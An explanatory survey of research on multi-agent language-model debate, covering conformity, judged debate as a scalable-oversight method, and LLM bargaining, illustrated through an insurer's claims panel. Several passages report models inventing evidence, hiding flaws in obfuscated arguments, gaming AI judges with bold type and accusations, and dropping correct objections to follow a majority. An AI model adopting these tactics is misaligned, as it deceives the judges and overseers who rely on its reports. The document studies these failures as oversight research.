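| Random verdicts | 78.2% |
| Real verdicts, no reasoning | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

A second look alone produced most of the agreement. The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in all four later conditions, so seeing their peers' verdicts hardly affected how many they changed, but it did affect the direction. In the real exchange, 96.3% of changes went towards the majority that the judge had seen. Even when the judges were shown random verdicts, 89.5% of changes did. One judge that had found a real bug withdrew its objection because most of the other reviewers had called the program correct.

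It is less clear why different models would agree more after a second look. The judges had to give their verdict on the first line, before any reasoning, so some first verdicts may have been mistakes that they corrected on a second reading. Being asked to look again may also have pushed the judges towards "correct", the most common verdict, which would raise agreement even if they understood the program no better. Comparing accuracy before and after the second look would help distinguish these explanations.

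### Answers that nobody could read

Restricting the analysis to 291 of the 600 programs makes debate look more decisive than it was. The experiment dropped a program as soon as any judge's response lacked a readable verdict. The first exchange removed 277 programs in this way, and these were the more contested ones:

| | Dropped at first exchange | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Had split the judges 4–3 | 31.1% | 3.7% |
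| Majority right at the first vote | 70.8% | 92.0% |

An insurer could not drop such claims and would have to treat them as unsettled. The 99.3% unanimity figure therefore applies to the easier half of the programs.

Unreadable responses were a moderate sign that the majority's first vote was wrong. These figures imply that 76% of the programs the majority first judged wrongly were dropped, compared with 40% of those it judged correctly, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The cause is ambiguous, as it was for the missing answers that Pitre and colleagues counted. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 cases, so this warning sign may depend on how that model formats its answers to hard questions, and could disappear if the insurer replaced it. The rise in unanimity did not depend on Doubao, since among the other six judges it went from 55.4% to 95.3% after one exchange.

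### Two results for solitary reflection

Batra and colleagues found much less agreement when models reconsidered alone. They used three copies of one model at a time and repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In the longest runs, the agents answered 600 questions over twelve rounds. In the control, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. The table gives the share of groups that disagreed at first but were unanimous by round twelve:

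| | Debate | Solitary reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.5% | 35.4% |

Part of the contrast with the seven judges arises because their 83.6% after a second look includes programs on which they had agreed from the start. Qwen's figure for solitary reflection across all 600 questions is, by coincidence, also 83.6%. It is fairer to compare only contested cases. Of the 159 programs that had divided the seven judges, at least 71% became unanimous after the second look, which is still about twice the rate that Batra and colleagues found.

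The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Seven judges | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | seven different models | one model, three times |
| Task | is this program correct? | knowledge, values and safety |
| Temperature | 0 | 1.0 |
| Answer format | verdict first, up to 400 tokens | answer last, up to 2,048 tokens |

Temperature, which sets how random the generated text is, could explain much of the gap. At a temperature of 1.0, each revision is partly a new draw. If three copies each answered "pay" with probability 0.7 and drew a new answer every round, they would be unanimous 37% of the time, however many rounds they ran. The real agents did not draw from scratch, because they could see their earlier answers. This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, because after the first revision at least one agent changed its answer again in 86% of the solitary Llama groups but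 only 20% of the Qwen groups.

Whether the debaters are copies of one model or different models may matter for a related reason. Copies of one model disagree at first only because of random sampling, so they disagree on questions where the model's answers vary from sample to sample, and longer reasoning may not make those answers consistent. Seven different models can disagree because one of them misread the program, an error it might correct on a second reading.

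The task also made agreement easier for the seven judges. They had only two possible verdicts, and one was usually right. When they disagreed, the vote was rarely close, so they could often reach unanimity after one or two judges changed their votes. Batra and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and moral dilemmas without a reference answer.

The answer format could have a similar effect, because a judge that gives its verdict before reasoning has more to reconsider later. The two experiments differ in all these features at once, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters most. Running the seven judges again at a temperature of 1.0 would be an easy first test.

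The experiments agree that debate improves accuracy only slightly. Batra and colleagues found that debate was more accurate than a vote over the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. The martingale model of debate would predict roughly such small gains, which are far smaller than the rise in unanimity.

### How agents conform

Conformity in debate means adopting an answer because other agents hold it. This may not be visible in a transcript, because an agent can write its reasons after it has in effect already switched. Batra and colleagues tested for this by taking agents that were going to change their answer and making them answer before they had written any reasoning. Of the Qwen agents that changed after reading their peers, 65.4% already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22.3% of those that changed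 while reflecting alone. The same gap was 17 points for Llama and 36 for Gemma.

An adjuster who reads the transcript of a debate about a water-damage claim should therefore be cautious about a sentence such as "having considered the plumber's timeline, I now agree". The timeline may have persuaded the model, or the model may have changed its answer when it read its peers' messages and found the justification later.

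Peers' reasoning still affected Qwen agents, shifting their preferences about twice as much as peers' answers did when each was sent alone. Among the seven judges, however, adding reasoning to the verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points. These findings are compatible because the verdicts alone had already brought unanimity to 89.6%, leaving little room for an increase, and the judges saw only short excerpts of the reasoning.

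The description of a peer also affected all three models, and a strong or poor track record had more effect than calling the peer a professor or an ordinary member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. If the insurer labels one of its agents "senior claims expert", the label may change the outcome without adding any information, though a reliable record of past accuracy could be worth including.

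Conformity usually strengthens the initial majority. When three agents began with a 2–1 split and ended in agreement, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. This helps when the majority is right, but when it was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimously on the same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% when the agents reflected alone.

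Batra and colleagues also calculated the effective number of independent voters in the groups that had disagreed at first. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and three agents working alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hard arithmetic and science questions. Agents adopted the most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%. Conformity was high even when each agent saw only two peers, and it increased when a higher temperature made the first answers more varied. In the worst case, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the group's vote got right.

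One study compared debate with solitary self-correction and with a control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and was no more accurate.

### The failure rate depends on the protocol and the model

Debate does not always produce agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion*, three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered medical questions and then revised once after reading each other's answers. The rise in deadlocks after standard debate, and its disappearance under a changed prompt, occurred on both sets of questions:

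| Questions without a majority | MedQA | MedThink-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before standard debate | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| After standard debate | 15.2% | 14.2% |
| After debate with the changed prompt | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The changed prompt required agents to support each claim with a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. During the debate, they also had to say whether they agreed with specific claims by others, and they were not to switch merely because others disagreed. Because the experiment tested these instructions together, it doesn't show which of them prevented the deadlocks.

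The model also mattered. With Llama 3.3 70B in place of Qwen, standard debate left only 2% of 100 MedThink-Bench questions without a majority. An insurer could therefore change its failure rate severalfold by changing the prompt or the model, even if the claims and evidence stayed the same.

The changed prompt produced more majorities but not more correct answers. On MedQA, accuracy was 84.2% after standard debate and 81.4% with the changed prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. It is unclear how often deadlocks coincided with errors. If the 76 MedQA questions without a majority were counted as wrong, the majority must have been right on 421 of the other 424, which is hard to believe for this model. The accuracy figure probably excludes those questions or uses a fallback answer for them, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

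Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Beyond Single Models*, changed only which model led the debate. Their agents had to decide whether an instruction to a robot was clear. An example of an unclear instruction is one to move "a few" blocks. The leader either called the instruction clear or proposed a question to ask the user, and two followers accepted or rejected the proposal. If either follower rejected it, the leader tried again, for up to five rounds. The same three models took part every time:

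| Leader | No consensus | Success alone | Success leading a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.7% | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 31.7% | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 33.3% | 80.0% | 48.3% |

Gemma was the best of the three models when working alone, but the debates it led failed to settle more often than those led by the other two, and they did worse than Gemma alone. Every leader had the same instructions, so ambiguity in them cannot explain the difference. Gemma may have proposed sound questions that weaker followers rejected, or it may have been bad at revising its proposals.

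The exact rates are uncertain, because a table in the same paper implies different failure rates of 10%, 15% and 18%. Mistral has the lowest rate and Gemma the highest in both sets of figures. It would be more useful for an insurer to know whether the same instructions caused trouble under all three leaders.

### Measuring uncertainty during a debate

A final vote discards most of what happened in a debate. *The Value of Variance* instead calculates three scores from the whole record of answers:

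- **Within agents:** how often agents change their answer from one round to the next, combined with how many finish with a different answer from the one they started with.
- **Between agents:** the share of pairs of agents that disagree, averaged over all rounds.
- **For the system:** the average of how widely answers were spread over the debate, whether agents still disagreed at the end, and how many agents could each have changed the decision by being absent.

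The first two scores can help distinguish the forms of not settling. If one model keeps answering "pay" and the other keeps answering "refuse", the score within agents is zero and the score between agents is at its maximum. If they keep swapping answers, both scores are high. If they agree in every round but keep changing their answer, only the score within agents is high.

In the experiments, five different open models debated for five rounds. On school arithmetic problems, the system score averaged 0.67 when the final answer was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. All three scores were higher for wrong answers. They correlated strongly with one another, so recording all three may add less information than one would expect from their definitions.

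This need not conflict with the result from the seven judges, whose errors all ended in unanimity. The system score includes the spread of answers in earlier rounds, so it can stay above zero after a unanimous finish. The models and tasks also differed, and some debates may have stayed divided to the end. The comparison is a good reason to keep the answers from every round, not only the last.

A faulty agent can raise the score, so a high score does not show that the question itself was uncertain. When the researchers made one of the five agents introduce subtle errors, the average system score on the same arithmetic problems rose from 0.285 to 0.522 and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 54.9%.

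Training the agents gave further evidence that some failures can be fixed. The researchers rewarded the agents for keeping their answers, agreeing and producing a clear decision, as well as for being right. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 68.4% to 92.3%. Averaged over all the datasets, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on the questions with the highest original system scores and by 2.1 points on those with the lowest. The questions with the lowest scores were easier and left less room for improvement, but the large gain on those with the highest scores means that many debates had failed on questions the agents could learn to answer.

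The same training lowered the average system score to 0.058. Because it rewards agreement directly, agents could learn to stop disagreeing in some cases where they are still wrong. An insurer that used this kind of training would have to remeasure how well the scores predict errors.

### When one agent holds the decisive fact

In the experiments so far, all agents had the same evidence, but agents on a real panel may not. One might have the policy and another the plumber's report, while all have the customer's statement. Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which the information everyone shares points to the wrong choice and the group can find the right one only by pooling what individual members know. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) applies the design to language models. The agents are not told that their information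 differs.

For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic tested groups of four agents in which only one or a few members had the facts needed for the right decision. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that groups from most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, were right about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the evidence was right almost every time.

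The group as a whole had all the evidence it needed, so the errors came from how the agents shared facts or how they weighed them. Adding more agents with the same common information could make the problem worse, because the agent with the decisive fact would face a larger majority. For the insurer, the simplest remedy is to give every agent the whole file, if it fits.

### From small models to the strongest

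Much of the evidence on conformity comes from models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current systems. The seven judges, several of which were larger, varied widely in how often they changed their verdicts. On the same programs, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing those of its peers, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The judges ranked in almost the same order when the peers' verdicts were random. An average rate of conformity therefore doesn't reliably predict how often a particular model will conform.

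Some evidence suggests that newer models hold their positions better. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* tested groups that included GPT-5.6 models on 50 political and social questions. Agents finished with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Batra and colleagues, by contrast, found some of debate's largest effects on Qwen3.5-9B on questions of this kind. Compared with solitary reflection, debate raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy. However, the studies used different protocols as well as different models, and agents that agreed from the start had little reason to change, so greater capability is only one possible explanation.

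The tone of the prompt could still affect whether newer models appeared to settle. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the group, when the instructions for a reply were friendly, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when they were hostile. The options they chose changed far less. An insurer that ended its debates when the agents said they agreed would largely be measuring the tone of its own instructions, so it should compare the agents' answers instead.

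If the strongest models conform less, more of their disagreements will last, and a lasting disagreement may be a better warning than it is among small models. Conferring can still make them less accurate. In the hidden-profile experiment, even the Mythos 5 groups were wrong in about 15% of runs on a problem that a single well-informed agent almost always solved. The insurer can check its own models on a few hundred old claims with known outcomes. It would record the models' first votes, then run both a debate and a round in which each model reconsiders alone, and compare how well the disagreement left after each predicts errors.

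## Judged debate and bargaining: when the parties are opposed

Opposed parties have a reason to keep disagreeing. A debater that concedes loses the debate, and a negotiator that concedes gets a worse price. Lasting disagreement between them is therefore normal and is weak evidence about the question. Between cooperating models it can be a warning, because each model was free to adopt a better answer.

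Suppose the insurer assigns one model to argue for "pay" and another to argue for "refuse" on every claim. The models will disagree on easy and hard claims alike, so their disagreement is no evidence that a claim is hard (its likelihood ratio is exactly 1). The insurer has to look instead at how confident the judge is after hearing both sides. In bargaining, if the insurer's agent and a customer's agent fail to agree on a settlement, it is useful to ask whether any settlement would have suited both.

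### Honest argument as a winning strategy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this claim holds, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium.

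"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday, where Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. Among cooperating models, the same switch might be a useful correction.

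A short debate can in principle settle a question that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. If her total is wrong, her count for the lower or upper half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob points out which. They keep halving the range, and after about 30 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that optimal debaters with unlimited computing power could settle a very large class of problems this way, even if the judge has only modest abilities.

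Competition alone does not guarantee that the truth wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats this as a property of the debate's design, measured by how rarely the judge errs when both debaters play optimally. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analysed a debate in which statements carry no penalty and each debater cares only about the verdict. Such a debate always has an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing about the answer from the statements. Irving and colleagues in effect assume that lies do carry a penalty, because an opponent can expose them.

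Chen and colleagues also ran competitive debates about whether GPT-4's responses contained errors. Debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and performance fell with more rounds. The outcome depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B debated, the average score for detecting errors was 56 out of 100 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 80 with Llama as judge. Either model alone scored about 82.

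### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, dishonest debaters could often exploit this by building a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

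Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, which are far harder to find. Asked whether the number has prime factors smaller than itself, the honest debater says yes and presents the test with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater says no and offers two claims:

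1. RSA-2048 has no such factor below some number X.
2. RSA-2048 has no such factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot say which. A debater that could always identify a false claim could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong without knowing which, so the judge hears two long arguments, each met with a vague objection.

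Spot checks barely help a judge assess a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are right or that exactly one is wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps at random and finds no error, the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.5%. The judge still cannot decide, although the question has a definite answer that both debaters know. Checking every step would settle the question but make the debate unnecessary.

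Barnes and Christiano think a judge could avoid being fooled by the RSA trick by learning that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where they could find no reliable difference between honest and obfuscated arguments. A debater can construct an obfuscated argument by repeatedly adding a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. Ten such subclaims would include about five false ones, and even the debater would not know which.

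The experiments also produced debates that could go on forever. Under one set of rules, a randomly selected debater chose which part of the argument to examine next, and a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it was selected. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by making debaters give up a small part of their score to continue. The debate ends when neither will do so. The endless debates came from a tactic that the rules allowed, so they would have been no reason to think the physics was uncertain.

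### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed which debater has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
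4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns more when Bob's probabilities are further off in the direction she predicted. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only guess, and will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's figure is off by just 0.1. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she earns almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate herself.

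Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument by doubting every step a little. To protect honest provers, the theorem requires their arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies. If each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being discredited, the majority could be certain to fall, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong.

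If an honest prover has a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims, it can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can also win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, using only moderately more computing power than the prover. But the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument and ρ is larger for more fragile arguments. With three levels, the reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so fragile arguments produce a very weak training signal. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level.

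The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. For an insurer, a rejection would therefore mean that the prover had not given a robust argument, though its answer might still be right. A claim supported by several independent witnesses is more likely to pass than one that depends on an unbroken chain of timestamps.

Three of the authors found and corrected an error in how the first version of the theorem defined stability. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, for debaters trained close to an equilibrium. No one has yet shown that training real language models brings them that close.

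### What judges do after a debate

In the newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people. In the debates, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of questions about ten unfamiliar technologies, including mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge questioned it.

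| Human judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, since each group had fewer than a hundred judges.

The judges also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those who had read a debate on the question they were judging were right 61.3% of the time. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 made up 27.6% of the total and were right 75.0% of the time, so the others must have been right about 56% of the time. As a warning of error, confidence below 85 has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. An insurer that acted only on the confident judgments would send 72% of its claims to an adjuster and still get a quarter of the rest wrong.

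Results for model judges were mixed. These are the figures for four of them when they had no instructions about what to believe beforehand:

| Model judge's accuracy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, so the insurer can't assume that a model judge's verdict after a debate is better than its initial one.

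Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which were told to hold a false belief. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly through the kind of conformity found among cooperating debaters. Panels that voted after the debate reached 53.8%.

Letting the second debater choose its side makes disagreement informative again. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher after hearing both models than after hearing only the proposer. The other two pairings showed no measurable difference. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

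The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. This rule is plausible, but it rests on five pairings and needs more testing. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, so an insurer could have a critic comment once and then ask the judge for a verdict.

Extra rounds may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models using rewards from an AI judge, and a further rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. But the debater with the last word learned to use bold type and capital letters and to make accusations against its opponent. A judge that becomes more certain after another round may be responding to these tactics.

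The best evidence on calibration comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Human judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, in which they received one-sided advice.

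Earlier experiments help explain the mixed record. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues extended this result to weaker model judges in 2024. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when there was no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving the judge missing evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

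Few experiments let the judge decline to answer. One exception, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), let a model judge vote or ask for another round, and recorded how often the judge finished without an answer. To find out whether the judge's indecision predicts errors, an insurer would need both that record and the accuracy of forced verdicts on the same cases.

### Three reasons for no deal

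A failure to agree in a negotiation has a cause, even though there is no correct answer for a judge to find. There may be no terms that suit both sides. Such terms may exist, but each side may hide its limits and hold out for more. Or the agents may fail to reach a deal that they should have accepted, given their interests and information.

If no terms suit both sides, walking away is the right result. *PieArena* (2026) defines a party's walk-away value as the most it could get outside the negotiation. It also allows for deal-breakers, which a party will not accept at any price. For example, a customer might reject any settlement with a confidentiality clause, even if the payment is generous. More rounds or a better model would not produce a deal unless someone changed the terms on offer.

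Private information can prevent a deal even when both agents are competent and know what they want. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple case in 1983, which can be recast as a claim settlement. The insurer privately knows the most it will pay, *v*, and the customer privately knows the least they will accept, *c*. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other. Both sides submit sealed figures, and if the insurer's offer is at least as high as the customer's demand, they settle halfway between the two figures.

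In the standard equilibrium, over the range where a settlement is possible, the two sides submit:

offer = (2/3)*v* + 1/12

demand = (2/3)*c* + 1/4

| Insurer's maximum | Customer's minimum | Offer | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.617 | 0.583 | settle at 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.583 | no deal, although one was possible |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.383 | 0.583 | no deal, and none was possible |

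In the middle row, any figure from 0.50 to 0.70 would leave both sides at least as well off. The insurer could have made a deal more likely by offering more than 0.550, but it would then have paid more to every customer whose demand was already low enough. At 0.550 these two effects balance. The customer faces the same trade-off when lowering their demand.

Under these formulas, the two sides settle only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. This happens in (3/4)²/2, or 28.1%, of meetings, although a deal would produce a gain in 50%. The missed deals tend to be those with small gains, so the two sides miss 44% of the beneficial deals but only 16% of the total benefit. If the insurer knows only that a negotiation failed, there is a 30% chance that a beneficial deal was possible.

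Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no change of rules can remove this problem entirely. As *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) explains their theorem, it applies when the two private values are independent and their possible ranges overlap. No bargaining procedure can then guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller, if all of these conditions hold:

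- Each side acts in its own interest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

The theorem covers procedures with any number of rounds and any amount of conversation. It does not apply if both limits are public, because a suitable price can then ensure that every beneficial trade takes place, as *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) points out. Two agents working for the same company could share their limits, so the theorem would not explain their failure to agree.

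But private information does not always lead to breakdown. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models in supply-chain negotiations with a benchmark of ideal play, which predicts agreement within two rounds whenever a deal would create a gain. By that standard, a missed deal or a long delay departs from ideal play even though some information is private.

Finally, the process can be faulty. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) tested sales agents on a simulated customer that accepted offers by a fixed rule. The paper describes "polite loops", in which an agent made a fluent and relevant proposal, was rejected, and then repeated the same approach in different words. The designers knew that an acceptable message existed, so they could attribute these deadlocks to the agents. The experiment had only 30 runs over six configurations,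 so it illustrates the fault better than it measures how common it is.

### Bargaining experiments with language models

To find out which cause is at work, an experimenter has to know both sides' limits. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) set the limits themselves and had five models negotiate in every combination of buyer and seller, including each model against itself. Each of the 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 items for up to ten rounds. A price that would benefit both sides existed for 400 of the items but not for the other 200.

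When a deal was possible, buyers' average success rates ranged from 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.0% for o3. Conceding quickly does not guarantee agreement, since Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but made the fewest deals and got the worst prices.

When a negotiation failed, it was usually because no deal had been possible. With o3 buying, about 8 of the 400 possible deals failed, as did about 190 of the 200 impossible ones, so a failure meant a 96% chance that no deal had been possible. With Gemini 2.5 Flash buying, the chance was only about 79%. Both percentages depend on the share of items with no suitable price, which was a third here.

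Some models also made deals that they should have refused. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, but in only 2.3% on average across all buyers. When o3 negotiated with itself, it made no such deals. An agreement therefore doesn't prove that acceptable terms existed, so the insurer should have an ordinary program reject any settlement outside its agent's limit.

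Because all pairings faced the same items and limits, differences in outcome can be attributed to the pairing. The design is less suited to showing whether a particular missed deal came from reasonable caution about the other side's limit or from poor negotiating. The deal rate also changes with training. When Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to imitate recorded negotiations, the models captured about twice as much of the gain but made fewer deals. After reinforcement learning, they made more deals again but lost some of the gain.

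*TERMS-Bench*, in which Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, can identify the fault more precisely because the other party is a fixed program. Twelve of the models closed between 95.1% and 99.9% of possible deals, while GPT-4o-mini closed only 52.2%. Each model also faced 600 negotiations where no deal should have happened, and the only mistake was one agreement by Qwen3.6-Plus. High deal rates are not hard to achieve, though, since a simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer closed 99.9% of possible deals.

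Zhang and colleagues then repeated negotiations, giving the model either the correct probabilities for the other party's hidden limit, urgency and stance or the facts themselves. Even with the facts, GPT-4o-mini closed almost none of the gap between its results and the best achievable ones, so its problem was acting on what it knew. Revealing the facts removed Claude Opus 4.7's whole shortfall, so it had lost value mainly because of uncertainty. The gap includes poor prices as well as missed deals, so it is weak evidence about breakdown for models that reached nearly every deal.

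Over ten rounds of negotiation, every frontier model's estimates of the other party's hidden characteristics stayed as inaccurate as before or became worse. Extending a stalled negotiation may therefore teach the agents little about each other.

Tone and stubbornness are easier to observe than hidden limits, but they are weaker evidence of why the parties did not settle. In the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), agents with warmer instructions tended to be more successful, while dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made. These are associations, and the warm instructions may have differed from the others in more than warmth. An agent can also be warm without conceding quickly, and quick concessions hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer.

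*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measures rigidity as the share of turns in which an agent repeats its offer or refuses to concede. In its example, the seller needs at least $225,000 and the buyer can pay at most $235,000. A seller that stays at $240,000 would count as completely rigid, and so would one that stays at $225,000, even though the first blocks a possible deal and the second has reached its limit.

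An insurer can test its own agent by choosing the limits for both sides and running many practice negotiations. In a real negotiation, it knows only its own limit. A neutral mediator might help. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies a model that learns each side's interests from a short conversation. But if the mediator's proposal depends on the limits each side reports, the customer has a reason to overstate their minimum and the insurer to understate its maximum.

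## Records of debates that ran long

An insurer can check the logs of its past debates to see whether long ones end badly. Logs can cover thousands of debates at little cost. But nobody chooses at random which debates run long, so long debates may differ from short ones in many ways besides length.

Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with three, five or seven agents. The agents were open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, well below the best current systems. The questions came from eight sets:

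- FinQA, on company finances
- HotpotQA and MuSiQue, "multi-hop" questions that require combining several facts
- MMLU-Pro and MedQA, multiple-choice questions on academic and medical subjects
- Ethics, on moral judgments
- MBPP and LiveCodeBench, on programming

Outside the programming tasks, debates normally had the five-round limit described earlier. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had gone past the first round. Language models then labelled what had gone wrong in each of these, often giving a debate several labels.

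To check the labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the detailed labels. The automatic labels also matched the agreed human ones well, with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the check covered only failed debates, it does not show how the labels perform on successful ones.

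### Length and error

The record includes how many rounds each debate took and whether its final answer was right:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended after one round | 21.8% | 4.7% | 82.1% |
| Took more than one round | 34.1% | 39.4% | 46.4% |

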